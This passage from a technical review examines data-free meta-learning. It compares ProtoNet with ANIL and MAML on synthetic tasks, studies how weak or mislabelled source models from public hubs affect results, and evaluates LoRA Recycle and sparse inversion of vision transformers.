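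On real data, ProtoNet leads ANIL by 1.3 to 3.2 points. It mostly still leads with synthetic tasks, but by less. Over the four settings with a real-data comparison, the lead averages 2.3 points with real training data, 0.6 with PURER and 0.4 with TDFML (both BEST). The clearest change is on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, where a three-point lead becomes a small deficit with TDFML. The lead also shrinks in the other three settings, but those changes are within the margins of error or close to them.

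The TDFML paper's comparison of real and synthetic training data hides this effect because its synthetic results include mixup for ProtoNet but not for ANIL. As printed, ProtoNet's lead on synthetic CIFAR-FS tasks is 1.5 and 2.9 points, much like the 1.3 and 3.2 on real data. Mixup accounts for about 1.1 points of each synthetic lead. Hu and colleagues report no result for ANIL with mixup, so it is unclear whether ANIL would gain as much. Their experiment with feedback on task difficulty has the same mismatch, but each learner can be compared with and without feedback, which added 1.07 points on average for ANIL and 0.92 for ProtoNet.

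If inversion loses details that any learner needs to tell real photographs apart, the better learner has less information to exploit, which would explain its smaller lead. The two learners are closest on miniImageNet, where synthetic training reduces accuracy the most.

Results also vary between training runs, and the TDFML margins don't account for this. *Labeled-Data-Free Meta-Learning*, in which source models label real images, compares the two families over five runs with different unlabelled images and starting weights. ProtoNet scored 33.6% and MAML 32.7% on 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, and 48.7% and 48.1% on 5-shot tasks. Neither difference was statistically significant. The standard errors on the 1-shot scores were 1.2 and 1.6 points, so single runs typically varied by about three points. If TDFML runs vary as much, a lead of one or two points on any one dataset could be due to chance,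 and the case for ProtoNet depends on its consistency across datasets.

### How close is a gradient step to a class average?

The two learners look very different on paper, but a single gradient step on the last layer does nearly the same thing as averaging. Let h_j be the feature vector of support image j, c_k the average feature vector of class k, and p_jk the probability that the unadapted classifier gives to class k for image j. The last layer has one row of weights w_k for each class. After a step of size α on the cross-entropy loss over n support images, the new row is

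$$w'_k = w_k + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j}\big(\mathbb{1}[y_j=k]-p_{jk}\big)\,h_j$$

Suppose every row starts at zero, so that every p_jk is 1/N. With the same number of images in each class, this simplifies to

$$w'_k = \frac{\alpha}{N}\,(c_k-\bar c)$$

where c̄ is the average of the N prototypes. ANIL's adapted classifier then consists of prototypes too, measured from their common centre. ProtoNet's score for a query vector h, with squared distance, expands to

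$$-\|h-c_k\|^2 = 2\,c_k^{\top}h-\|c_k\|^2-\|h\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every class and has no effect on the prediction. The learners therefore differ in the scale of their scores and in the term ‖c_k‖², which stops a class from winning merely because its average vector is long. (Hu and colleagues print ProtoNet's formula with the distance unsquared. If their code does the same, the correspondence is looser.)

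ANIL departs from this simple case when it learns its starting point or takes more steps. TDFML's formula for gradient-based learners has one adaptation step, whereas Raghu and colleagues used five in training and ten in testing. When both were trained on real data, Raghu and colleagues' ANIL scored four points higher on 1-shot miniImageNet tasks than Hu and colleagues' version. The number of steps may explain part of this gap, so ANIL is probably not at its best in the data-free comparisons. ProtoNet may not be either, since Hu and colleagues' version also scores below the original.

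### A wrong label in the support set

Inversion sometimes fails, and an image that should show a fox looks more like a train. Suppose this happens to one of the five fox images in a support set, and that foxes have feature vectors near (5, 0) and trains near (0, 5). ProtoNet averages the five feature vectors, so the bad image moves the fox prototype from (5, 0) to (4, 1). Real foxes are still much closer to it than to the train prototype. In a 1-shot task, the bad image is the only fox image, so the fox prototype is at (0, 5), among the trains.

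One step of ANIL from a zero start makes the same error in the same proportion, because its rows are differences between class averages. The learners diverge with more steps. At each step, an image's weight in the update to its labelled class's row is one minus the probability it currently gets for that class. After the first step, the good fox images might get 80% and the mislabelled one 10%. The mislabelled image then has a weight of 0.9 in the next step and each good one 0.2, so it has 4.5 times the influence of a good image. The more steps the learner takes, the more closely it fits the mistake. In full MAML the error also affects the feature layers, which process every image in the task.

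Hu and colleagues point out that wrong query-set labels do a different kind of harm, by making the outer-loop loss misleading. That loss updates every layer of either learner. On this reasoning, ProtoNet and one-step ANIL should tolerate support-set errors about equally well, and MAML with many steps should do worse. Hu and colleagues don't report separate scores for the two learners in their experiments with mislabelled source models, so the prediction is untested.

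### Classes that change their numbers

Class 3 might be foxes in one combined task and trains in the next. ProtoNet has no parameters tied to class numbers, so renumbering a task's classes only renumbers its predictions. ANIL and MAML have a starting row of classifier weights for each number, so if the rows differ, the 120 possible numberings of one 5-way task can give 120 different adapted classifiers. The outer loop has to learn starting rows that work for whatever class is assigned to each number, and updates from different tasks pull each row in unrelated directions.

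The problem fades if the inner loop runs for long enough, but one step is too few. *Convergence of Meta-Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation over Partial Parameters* (2020) notes that ANIL's inner loss can be strongly convex, meaning it has a single lowest point. Gradient descent with a suitable step size then approaches that point wherever the rows start.

The results give no sign that combined tasks suit ProtoNet better than ANIL, although they should for the reasons above. TDFML, which recombines classes, had higher BEST accuracy than PURER, which doesn't, by an average of 3.5 points for ANIL and 3.6 for ProtoNet. This test is indirect because TDFML also adds soft labels and a generator.

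Ignoring the numbering is much more harmful. On real miniImageNet tasks, Raghu and colleagues trained one network on many tasks at once, without an inner loop or a task-specific last layer. They then discarded the last layer and classified by comparing features. The network scored 26.5% with one shot, compared with 32.9% for a network with random weights. The same problem kept the single model that Hu and colleagues distilled without an adaptation step at chance level. A gradient-based learner needs to adapt its last layer to each task during training so that its features don't have to change with the numbering.

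### Soft labels as weights

Both learners can use soft labels on the support images. The weighted prototypes in *Labeled-Data-Free Meta-Learning* follow from modelling each class's feature vectors as a spherical Gaussian, whose best-fitting centre is their weighted average. In the gradient step above, the source model's probability for class k, M_k(x_j), replaces the indicator 1[y_j = k].

The two learners treat rare classes differently. If one of 25 support images has a 30% probability of being a clock and the other 24 have 2% each, the weights for "clock" add up to 0.78. The most clock-like image then makes up only 38% of the prototype, which lies fairly near the average of the whole support set. ProtoNet still treats clocks as a class like any other. A gradient step from zero gives the clock class a small row and lowers its constant term by 0.17α, because the class is rarer than the one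 in five that the untrained classifier predicts. The gradient-based learner thus learns how common each class is, which doesn't help on test tasks with equally common classes. With hard labels, no image would count as a clock, so ProtoNet would have no clock prototype.

Sun and colleagues lessen the problem by giving more weight to tasks whose images are spread evenly over the classes. For ProtoNet, switching to hard support labels lowered 1-shot accuracy on miniImageNet from 33.6% to 31.1%, and removing the task weights lowered it to 31.0%. For MAML, they compared their method with KD-MAML, which uses hard support labels and no task weights. KD-MAML scored 28.3% with one shot and 36.3% with five, while their method scored 32.7% and 48.1%. Changing how labels enter the inner loop and adding task weights therefore raised 5-shot accuracy by about 12 points, while the choice between MAML and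 ProtoNet changed it by 0.6.

On synthetic images, soft labels likewise added about two points both for BiDf-MKD, which uses MAML, and for TDFML with ProtoNet.

### What second derivatives cost

MAML's outer loop has to work out how a change in the starting weights would affect the adapted ones. For a single inner step, the outer gradient is

$$\big(I-\alpha\nabla^2_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(D^{s};\theta)\big)\,\nabla_{\theta'}\mathcal{L}(D^{q};\theta')$$

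Software can multiply the matrix of second derivatives by a vector without writing the matrix out, but this takes extra passes through the network. With several inner steps, the software must also keep every intermediate network in memory. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues, 2019) avoids storing them by computing the outer gradient from only the end point of the inner loop, so it needs no more memory than computing a single inner gradient. The simpler remedy is first-order MAML, which drops the second derivatives.

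ANIL's inner loop adapts only 645 of the roughly 29,500 parameters in a Conv4 for 5-way CIFAR-FS tasks. Raghu and colleagues found that ANIL adapts to a new task and makes predictions 4.1 times as fast as MAML. ProtoNet has no inner steps to differentiate through.

Second derivatives are also used to generate tasks in data-free learning. Hu and colleagues make PURER's images harder by backpropagating the outer loss to the pixels. With MAML or ANIL, the support images affect that loss only through the adapted weights, so their gradient consists entirely of second derivatives. The first-order shortcut would set this gradient to zero, and only the query images would get harder. With ProtoNet, the support images affect the loss through the class averages, so ordinary backpropagation gives them a gradient. An implementation that uses the shortcut would therefore generate different tasks for the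 two kinds of learner, even from the same source models.

### Feature reuse

Raghu and colleagues found that MAML mostly reuses its features, which further narrows the gap between the two families. They measured how similar each layer's output was before and after adaptation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The convolutional layers scored above 0.9 and the last layer below 0.5. They then took a network trained with ANIL, removed its last layer, and classified each query image by the cosine similarity between its features and those of the support images. On real miniImageNet tasks, this reached 48.0% accuracy with one shot and 62.2% with five, slightly more than the same kind of network with its adapted last layer (46.7% and 61.5%). A gradient-trained network can thus be used as a metric-based classifier at test time without losing accuracy.

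The training rule still matters. Accuracy fell to 38.3% and 43.0% when training also used cosine similarity. ProtoNet scored much higher with class averages and Euclidean distance, so metric-based training is not weak in general. The choice of similarity measure can matter more than the choice between gradient-based and metric-based learners.

Feature reuse works when the features suit the new tasks, which may not hold for a data-free learner that moves from synthetic images to photographs. *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025) links MAML's reliance on reuse to its loss of accuracy when the data distribution shifts. Adapting the lower layers helped in *Making Graph Neural Networks Worth It for Low-Data Molecular Machine Learning* (2020), where ANIL did consistently worse than MAML at learning from small sets of molecules and was statistically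 no better than ordinary pre-training. Full MAML might likewise adjust features learned from synthetic images to real photographs. Hu and colleagues describe how to run TDFML with MAML but report only ANIL and ProtoNet, so their results don't test this.

### Recent comparisons on real data

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to expect a large difference. *Toward Better Generalization in Few-Shot Learning through the Meta-Component Combination* (2025) lists miniImageNet results for small convolutional networks, still using the original 2017 figures for MAML and ProtoNet. Matching Networks, another metric-based method, trails MAML by five points in the one-shot setting and eight in the five-shot setting, so the gap between the two metric-based methods is larger than ProtoNet's lead over MAML. According to *Task-Level Contrastiveness for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2025), both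 kinds of method adapt well only when the new tasks resemble the training tasks.

MAML may have an extra difficulty with varied tasks. In *Data-Centric Meta-Learning for Robust Few-Shot Generalization* (2026), MAML's outer gradients were large but its weights stayed close to their starting values, which suggests that the gradients of different tasks cancel out. A pool of unrelated source models could make this worse, and the conflicting class numbers would add to it.

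Some applied work combines the two families using ProtoMAML. This method sets the last layer's starting weights to 2c_k and its biases to −‖c_k‖², the terms in ProtoNet's expanded score. It then takes gradient steps as MAML does. Because the starting values come from the support set, renumbering the classes no longer matters. *Automated Grading of Students' Handwritten Graphs* (2025) and *Hierarchic-EEG2Text* (2026), which decodes text from brain recordings, both use ProtoMAML with first-order gradients.

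### An experiment that would separate them

ProtoMAML would allow a clean test, because with zero gradient steps it is exactly ProtoNet. An experimenter could vary the number of steps from zero to ten, and whether they update only the last layer or the whole network, while keeping everything else the same.

The training tasks would have to be identical too. TDFML's generator favours images on which the current learner does badly, so ANIL and ProtoNet trained on different images in the published comparisons. The experimenter could generate one set of pseudo-tasks without that preference, store it, and train every learner on the same combined tasks in the same order. Repeating the experiment with real photographs of the same classes would show whether synthetic images shrink ProtoNet's lead. Corrupting a fixed share of the support labels, but not the query labels, would test the prediction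 that more adaptation steps do more harm when labels are wrong.

A fair comparison would require equal effort in tuning each learner's step size and the same 600 test tasks for all of them. The number of training runs matters most. With the variation that Sun and colleagues found, detecting a one-point difference would take about 80 independent runs of each learner. Using the same source models and tasks for both learners in each run would reduce that number, because much of the variation would then affect both scores equally.

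## What happens when source models are weak or mislabelled?

Most of these experiments used source models trained in-house, so the researchers knew what each one classified and how well. Someone who downloads 100 classifiers has to rely on what the publishers wrote, which is often very little. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face name a training dataset in their metadata. *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?* (Kahana, Nathan and colleagues, 2025) found that over 30% of 1.2 million models there had no model card (the page that describes a model), and another 28.9% had an empty one.

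Published descriptions of models can also be too favourable. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam et al., 2025) tested 500 popular models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral, and reports that about 88% of the models' authors overstated performance. The rate may differ for image classifiers.

### Two kinds of fault

Hu and colleagues distinguish mislabelled models, which classify something other than what their description states, from inaccurate ones. Their example of a mislabelled model is a classifier of Mars and Jupiter published as a classifier of dogs and cats. Inverting it produces pictures of Mars labelled "dog". If the pool also has a real dog classifier, the learner sees two unrelated kinds of "dog". Even if it doesn't, pictures of planets prepare the learner poorly for tasks about animals.

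A wrong name does harm only when a method matches classes from different models by name. Within one pseudo-task, the labels are just numbers, so a task of separating Mars from Jupiter is consistent even if the classes are misnamed. Much of the damage from a mislabelled model therefore probably comes from irrelevant images.

Inverting an inaccurate model produces images with distorted features. For example, if a classifier treats any brown patch as a fox, inversion yields brown patches labelled "fox". The classifier's confidence in the finished images doesn't indicate their quality, because gradient descent raises it for good and bad models alike.

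Inaccurate models can also put wrong labels inside a task, a more serious problem. *BatMan-CLR* (2023) gave real CIFAR-FS training images random wrong labels and trained four meta-learners on 5-way 5-shot tasks. The learners' accuracy fell by an average of 10.1% with 30% wrong labels and 27.4% with 60%. Ordinary training may suffer more, since *Is Meta-Learning Out?* (2025) found that MAML and ANIL withstood label noise better than a network trained on all the classes at once. MAML's accuracy still fell from 46.81% to 37.51% on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks over the noise levels tested.

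### Polluted pools

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of weak and mislabelled models by filling part of a CIFAR-FS pool with them, and they call the share of bad models the pollution rate. The mislabelled models classified satellite photographs, skin lesions, chest X-rays, handwritten characters and handwritten digits, but their classes were given CIFAR-FS names. On real 5-way 5-shot tasks, PURER scored 48.81% at a pollution rate of 10% and 41.02% at 80%, which is still six points above training from scratch.

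The next table gives accuracies (%) on 5-way 1-shot tasks. "Selection" is TDFML's mechanism for choosing source models, which the next part explains.

| Pollution rate | Mislabelled: PURER | Mislabelled: TDFML, no selection | Mislabelled: TDFML, selection | Inaccurate: PURER | Inaccurate: TDFML, no selection | Inaccurate: TDFML, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36.73 | 37.21 | 38.41 | 37.21 | 37.79 | 38.07 |
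| 20% | 35.42 | 35.92 | 37.23 | 36.59 | 36.92 | 38.43 |
| 40% | 34.37 | 34.97 | 36.52 | 35.18 | 35.88 | 37.40 |
| 60% | 33.02 | 33.86 | 35.81 | 34.24 | 34.92 | 36.01 |
| 80% | 31.87 | 32.51 | 34.90 | 32.75 | 33.34 | 35.76 |

Weak and mislabelled source models reduce accuracy by similar amounts. As the pollution rate rises from 10% to 80%, accuracy falls by 4.5 to 4.9 points without selection and by 2.3 to 3.5 points with it.

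The first few bad models seem to do the most harm. An earlier version of the paper reports that TDFML without selection had a 5-shot score of 47.51% at a pollution rate of 10% and 40.96% at 80%. The table has no row for a clean pool, but TDFML's main results give 57.11% for one. The score therefore fell by nearly ten points with the first 10% of bad models and by less than seven with the next 70%. A pool of just ten sound models gave 49.83%, which is higher than the score for the pool with 10% bad models.

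Task combination may be part of the reason, because it spreads bad classes across more tasks. If 10% of the stored classes come from bad models, about 41% of combined 5-way tasks contain at least one of them, and at 20% the share is 67%. PURER doesn't recombine classes, and in the earlier version of the paper it scored 50.16% at a pollution rate of 20%, while TDFML without selection scored 46.79%. The pollution experiments may also have differed from the main ones in some other way, such as training length, so the size of the first drop is uncertain.

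### Learning which models to use

TDFML gives every source model i a weight w_i, which starts at a random value. The probability of picking the model is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}$$

The weights then change as training goes on:

1. The method draws a batch S of source models according to these probabilities.
2. It generates pseudo-tasks from them and updates the learner.
3. It measures the learner's accuracy on two real validation tasks. This accuracy is the reward R.
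4. It compares R with b, a moving average of earlier rewards, and raises or lowers the weights accordingly.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot pass through step 1, because a model is either in the batch or not. Hu and colleagues therefore use a policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning that adjusts the probability of a choice according to how well it turned out:

$$W\leftarrow W+(R-b)\,\nabla_W\log\prod_{i\in S}p_i$$

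For a batch of m models, the gradient for w_i is 1 − m·p_i if model i is in the batch and −m·p_i if it isn't. Suppose the pool has 100 equally likely models, the method draws four, and the learner scores five percentage points above the moving average. The weights of the four models each go up by 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048, and the other 96 each go down by 0.002. If the learner had scored five points below the average, the changes would have the opposite signs.

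All the models in a batch share one reward, so a bad model drawn with three good ones gets the same credit, and only repeated draws can separate them. Accuracy also tends to rise early in training whichever models the method picks, which favours the models it happens to draw first. Nevertheless, Hu and colleagues found that the total probability of picking a sound model rose during training. Learning which models to pick increased the time for 10,000 iterations only from 2.65 to 2.70 hours.

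On 5-shot tasks with polluted pools, Hu and colleagues report gains over PURER of roughly two to four points, but these don't isolate the effect of selection. In the 1-shot table, TDFML scores 0.3 to 2.4 points higher with selection than without it, and the difference mostly grows with the pollution rate. In another experiment, the pool tripled in size during training while the pollution rate stayed the same, and selection added 1.8 to 3.5 points on 5-shot tasks. Selection also improved PURER by 1.5 to 2.0 points at pollution rates of 20% and 40%.

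Selection recovers only a small part of the lost accuracy. In the earlier version of the paper, it raised 5-shot accuracy at a pollution rate of 10% from 47.51% to 49.34%, still almost eight points below the clean pool. This may be partly because selection applies only to new tasks, so the buffer still holds tasks from before the weights had learned anything.

TDFML with selection is also not strictly data-free, because its reward depends on labelled validation tasks. If the two validation tasks are 5-way 5-shot with 15 query images per class, they require 200 labelled photographs. Hu and colleagues argue that this is far less than meta-training normally needs, but someone with only five photographs of beetles doesn't have that many. A fair test of selection would give the version without selection the same 200 photographs, for example to fine-tune the learner.

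Checking what a model classifies may not require labelled data. ProbeLog, a method from Kahana and colleagues, runs a fixed set of 4,000 varied photographs through a classifier and records how strongly each output responds to each photograph. It then uses CLIP to score how well each photograph matches a word such as "dog", and picks the output whose responses best fit those scores. In searches by name for one of 1,000 ImageNet classes, the top match was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. On 71 models downloaded from Hugging Face, it was right 34.0% of the time. That is too unreliable to identify every class, but telling a chest X-ray classifier from an animal classifier should be much easier.

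### Weighting tasks by confidence and balance

*Labeled-Data-Free Meta-Learning* uses the source models to label real images instead of inverting the models. It can evaluate the models without labelled data because the images are fixed, and a bad model often gives them uncertain or lopsided labels. Inversion would instead change the images until even a bad model classified them confidently.

The method measures vagueness by entropy, H(p) = −Σ p ln p. This is zero when all the probability is on one class and ln 5, about 1.61, when it is spread evenly over five. If source model t gives image x_n the soft label M_t(x_n), and there are N images, the weight of its tasks is

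$$w_t=\exp\!\Big(-\alpha\,\frac1N\sum_{n}H\big(M_t(x_n)\big)+\beta\,H\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n}M_t(x_n)\Big)\Big)$$

The α term lowers the weight when the labels of individual images are uncertain, and the β term raises it when the images are spread evenly over the classes. Both α and β are 0.5 in the experiments. The table shows the resulting weights for three hypothetical source models that each label 100 images with five classes.

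| Source model's soft labels | Average entropy of the labels | Entropy of the average label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on one class, with 20 images for each class | 0.78 | 1.61 | 1.52 |
| 80% on the same class for every image | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 20% on every class for every image | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

The second model would get the same score as the first based on confidence alone, but it is useless because it puts every image in the same class. With α and β both at 0.5, the weight can range from 1 to √5 (about 2.24), so the worst task still counts at least about 45% as much as the best one.

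To check the task weights, Sun and colleagues drew 200 training tasks from miniImageNet and measured the cross-entropy between the soft labels and the true labels. Its correlation with the weight was −0.56, so tasks with higher weights tended to have more accurate labels, but the weight accounts for only about 31% of the variation in cross-entropy. The true label is also unclear when a photograph belongs to none of the source model's classes, as is normal in this method. Weighting by confidence or balance alone gave much weaker correlations. It also gave lower 1-shot accuracy on miniImageNet, at 32.7% for confidence and 31.9% for balance, against 33.6% for both, but the standard errors of 1.2 to 3.1 points are larger than these differences.

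Sun and colleagues also replaced part of their miniImageNet pool with untrained networks with random weights. 1-shot accuracy stayed at about 33% to 34% with 3 to 30 bad models (counting the three weak ones already in the pool), began to fall once there were more than 60, and dropped sharply when nearly all the models were bad.

The paper credits the task weights for this tolerance, but the experiment has no unweighted version for comparison. Untrained networks may also be unusually harmless, because they tend to give every image almost the same soft label, which a learner can match without learning anything wrong. A chest X-ray classifier could do more damage, because it might sort photographs of insects confidently and evenly into meaningless groups and so receive a high weight.

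### Why not choose the most accurate models?

A simpler alternative to learned selection is to use the models with the highest accuracy on their own tasks. Hu and colleagues tested this rule with a pool of models trained on flowers, CIFAR-FS, birds and miniImageNet. Choosing by accuracy scored 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points below learned selection in all eight combinations of test dataset and number of shots. On 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, it scored 38.52%, compared with 43.97% for learned selection.

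The main reason given for not choosing source models by accuracy is that high accuracy often reflects an easy task. A classifier can tell apples from trains by colour alone and score 95%, while one that separates foxes, wolves and dogs may score 70% and have learned much finer features. Choosing by accuracy therefore favours models from easy datasets, which may have little to do with the new tasks, and makes the pool less varied.

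The results only partly fit this explanation. The rule had its largest deficits on flower tasks, where it trailed learned selection by 6.6 points with one shot and 5.7 with five. Flowers are the easiest of the four datasets, so a rule that favours flower classifiers should do relatively well there. The scores for learned selection also match TDFML's single-dataset results exactly, so part of the gap may come from the pools and not from the selection rule.

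Sun and colleagues' results give some independent support. They picked the source model with the highest validation accuracy on its own task and fine-tuned it on each support set. On miniImageNet, this scored 24.5% with one shot and 31.6% with five, respectively about four and six points below training from scratch. On Omniglot, the same method beat training from scratch by 6 to 31 points, but there the source models had all started from a network trained with MAML, so they were already good at adapting to new tasks. People who download models rarely have the data to measure their accuracy and would have to rely on the published figure.

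### Four models from public repositories

Hu and colleagues came closest to real use in a test with four downloaded models: a ResNet-34, a large vision transformer, a ResNet-18 and a VGG19. TDFML scored 52.55% on 5-shot tasks from outside datasets. DFL2L scored 32.52%, but it requires all source models to share one architecture, so it is unclear how it ran on this pool.

The test shows that TDFML can run on large models that other people trained for their own purposes, but not how well it works with bad models. Hu and colleagues chose four sound classifiers whose training datasets they knew, so selecting among them could make little difference.

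A more realistic test would use every classifier returned by a search for relevant models, including those with no description. Kahana and colleagues' collection of 71 downloaded classifiers, with 400 outputs in total, would be a natural pool. The experimenters know what those outputs stand for, so they could hide the class names from the method and check afterwards which models it had used.

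## Does the approach carry over to large models and to generative ones?

The source models so far have mostly been Conv4s with about 30,000 parameters, while many image models that people download today are vision transformers with tens of millions. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. Its layers use attention, which lets every token use information from the others. Inverting such a model is slow. A large pre-trained model is also fairly good at few-shot learning by itself, so synthetic tasks are only worth the effort if they improve on that.

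### Recycling small add-ons

People rarely train a large model from the beginning for each task. They usually take a general one such as CLIP and fine-tune it. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes this cheap by freezing each weight matrix W and learning only a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

B and A are thin matrices. In ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, a typical 768 × 768 weight matrix has 589,824 entries. With a rank of 4, B and A together have 6,144, about 1% as many. People can publish the correction without the large model, so one large model can have many add-ons.

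Hu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Recycle*, treat each of these add-ons as a source model. The method works as follows:

1. Attach one LoRA to the frozen large model, which turns it into a classifier for that LoRA's task.
2. Invert this classifier into labelled images. As with small classifiers, the optimisation lowers a classification loss plus a penalty for unnatural images.
3. Build pseudo-tasks from the images, including extra ones that interpolate between the tasks of different LoRAs.
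4. Train a single new LoRA, the meta-LoRA, across all the pseudo-tasks. The large model stays frozen.
5. For a new task, pass the support images through the large model with the meta-LoRA attached and average their features within each class. Each query image gets the label of the closest average.

The last step uses ProtoNet with a very large network, only a small part of which was trained on synthetic tasks. It handles new tasks quickly because it needs no gradient steps.

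The main competitor, LoRAHub, takes a weighted sum of the existing LoRAs and tunes the weights on each new task. On 5-way 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, using CLIP's ViT-B with 16-pixel patches, LoRA Recycle scored 91.03% and LoRAHub 81.02%. With five shots, they were nearly equal, at 96.53% and 96.24%.

The version that scored 91.03% discards a quarter of each image's patches. Using all the patches, LoRA Recycle scored 89.69% with one shot and 97.05% with five. One of the paper's comparisons lists 91.03% and 97.05% together, although no single version reached both.

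Discarding patches doesn't reliably help. The next table gives 1-shot accuracies (%) for a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches. The first row uses class averages of CLIP's features with no add-ons.

| Method | CIFAR-FS | miniImageNet | VGG-Flower | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 75.69 | 78.38 | 86.47 | 77.71 |
| LoRAHub | 79.48 | 80.12 | 85.63 | 79.54 |
| LoRA Recycle, all patches | 87.37 | 84.65 | 91.92 | 85.81 |
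| 25% of patches discarded | 87.91 | 84.93 | 90.49 | 84.61 |
| 50% discarded | 88.41 | 85.61 | 90.29 | 84.85 |
| 75% discarded | 85.99 | 83.75 | 89.89 | 84.09 |

Every version beats LoRAHub on all four datasets, by at least 3.6 points. Discarding half the patches adds about a point on CIFAR-FS and miniImageNet but loses one or two on the flower and bird datasets. The 91.03% therefore partly reflects choosing the best of several settings for one dataset, and 89.69% is a fairer figure for the method.

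Some of the baselines look weak. Fine-tuning the whole model on the support set scored at chance (20%) on all four datasets, even with five shots. Hu and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, all probably too high for a pre-trained transformer. Fifty, Duan and colleagues (2023) used a learning rate of 0.00001 to train the CLIP-based learners in *Context-Aware Meta-Learning*.

### How much of the 91% comes from CLIP?

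The LoRAs were not trained on the test classes, as the data-free setting requires, but CLIP may have been, since it learned from 400 million captioned internet images. The 20 test classes of CIFAR-FS are everyday things that people often photograph.

Ferragu, Chagniot and Coyette (2024), in *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification*, tested CLIP on these classes without further training. With the class names but no support images, it scored 98.48% on 5-way CIFAR-FS tasks and 99.38% on miniImageNet tasks. CLIP thus already links the test classes to their names, so a user who knows the names could get a better result than LoRA Recycle's without a support set.

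Some of the test photographs may even have been in CLIP's training data. Ferragu and colleagues point out that CLIP's developers found a 5% overlap with CIFAR-100, the source of CIFAR-FS, and that this overlap raised CLIP's accuracy. The developers found no significant overlap with ImageNet, so miniImageNet is a cleaner test in this respect, though CLIP must still have seen other pictures of its classes.

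The next table compares accuracies (%) on 5-way CIFAR-FS tasks.

| Method | Network | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages, Fifty and colleagues | frozen CLIP ViT-B | 57.7 | 81.0 |
| Class averages, Ferragu and colleagues | frozen CLIP ViT-L, larger | 69.4 | 96.52 |
| Class averages, Hu and colleagues | frozen CLIP ViT-B | 78.06 | 94.09 |
| LoRAHub | CLIP ViT-B | 81.02 | 96.24 |
| LoRA Recycle, all patches | CLIP ViT-B | 89.69 | 97.05 |
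| Class names only, Ferragu and colleagues | frozen CLIP ViT-L | 98.48 | 98.48 |

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, frozen CLIP with class averages already reaches 78.06%, and LoRA Recycle adds 11.6 points with one shot and three with five shots. Most of LoRA Recycle's accuracy therefore comes from CLIP. TDFML's Conv4, trained on synthetic tasks, scored 41.91% with one shot, about half of frozen CLIP's accuracy.

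Three groups ran almost the same frozen baseline and got 1-shot scores that differ by 20 points. They may have enlarged the small photographs differently and used different distance measures. Fifty and colleagues attribute the weak results to low resolution. CLIP was trained on images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 49 times the area of the 32 × 32 photographs in CIFAR-FS. The baseline in the LoRA Recycle paper has the highest 1-shot score of the three, so Hu and colleagues did not inflate their gain by choosing a weak baseline.

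Resolution could also explain why LoRA Recycle gains most on CIFAR-FS, where its best version beats the best baseline by ten points, compared with an average of five on the other three datasets. Hu and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the difference between CIFAR-FS and CLIP's training data, which leaves more for the LoRAs to contribute. But the meta-LoRA could also have learned to handle blur from LoRAs fine-tuned on blurry, enlarged photographs, which would help with any class.

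LoRA Recycle gives similar gains when other networks replace CLIP. With DeiT-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet rather than internet captions, it scored 88.31% and LoRAHub scored 79.52%. With LV-ViT-M, a third transformer, the scores were 89.52% and 80.42%. ImageNet has many of the same kinds of object as CIFAR-FS, so these networks were also trained on objects like those in the test classes, but the gain of about nine points doesn't depend on CLIP having been trained on the test photographs.

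The gain shrinks when the LoRAs come from other datasets. Hu and colleagues trained the meta-LoRA on LoRAs for miniImageNet and bird photographs and tested it on CropDiseases, which contains pictures of diseased plants. With one example per class, it scored 80.19%, against 76.21% for a version of LoRAHub that also classifies by class averages. The meta-LoRA led by four to five points in all three arrangements of these datasets.

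### Making inversion affordable

Every step of inverting a vision transformer takes a lot of computation, and Hu, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *Sparse Model Inversion* that much of it is wasted on background patches. When they inverted an image and measured the two regions separately, the foreground patches reduced the classification loss from 10.78 to 0.12, while the background patches reduced it only to 10.69 and stayed close to their initial noise.

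Their method therefore stops optimising the background early. A vision transformer has an extra token, the class token, which collects information from all the patches and is used for the final classification. The attention weights from this token in the last layer show how much each patch contributes. At steps 50, 100, 200 and 300 of a 4,000-step run, the method drops the 30% of remaining patches with the lowest weights and leaves them out of all later computation. A 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches starts with 196 patches and ends with fewer than 50.

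With L patches and vectors of length D, the cost of one transformer layer is roughly

$$11LD^2 + 2L^2D$$

For ViT-B, where D is 768, cutting L from 196 to 46 lowers this by about 77%. Hu and colleagues measured savings of 74% to 76% over the whole run, which includes the early steps with more patches. With the method, inversion ran 3.79 times as fast for DeiT-Base and 2.57 times as fast for the smaller DeiT-Tiny. On one GeForce RTX 3090, DeiT-Base went from 1.19 to 4.51 steps a second, which cuts the time for 4,000 steps from about 56 minutes to 15. Generating a batch of images from each of 100 such source models would still take about 25 hours on that card, while FREE inverts 100 Conv4s in well under an hour.

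Sparse inversion did little harm to accuracy in two other uses of inverted images. One was quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits and needs sample images to set the range of its activations. An 8-bit DeiT-Base scored 79.63% on ImageNet with sparse images and 78.58% with complete ones, compared with 81.85% for the original network.

The other was distillation from a teacher network to a student on the inverted images. The figures are accuracies (%) on real photographs.

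| Teacher and student | Dataset | Teacher | Student, complete images | Student, sparse images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | CIFAR-10 | 90.23 | 69.51 | 90.08 |
| DeiT-Tiny | CIFAR-100 | 71.66 | 70.32 | 70.48 |
| DeiT-Base | CIFAR-10 | 95.36 | 90.02 | 95.10 |
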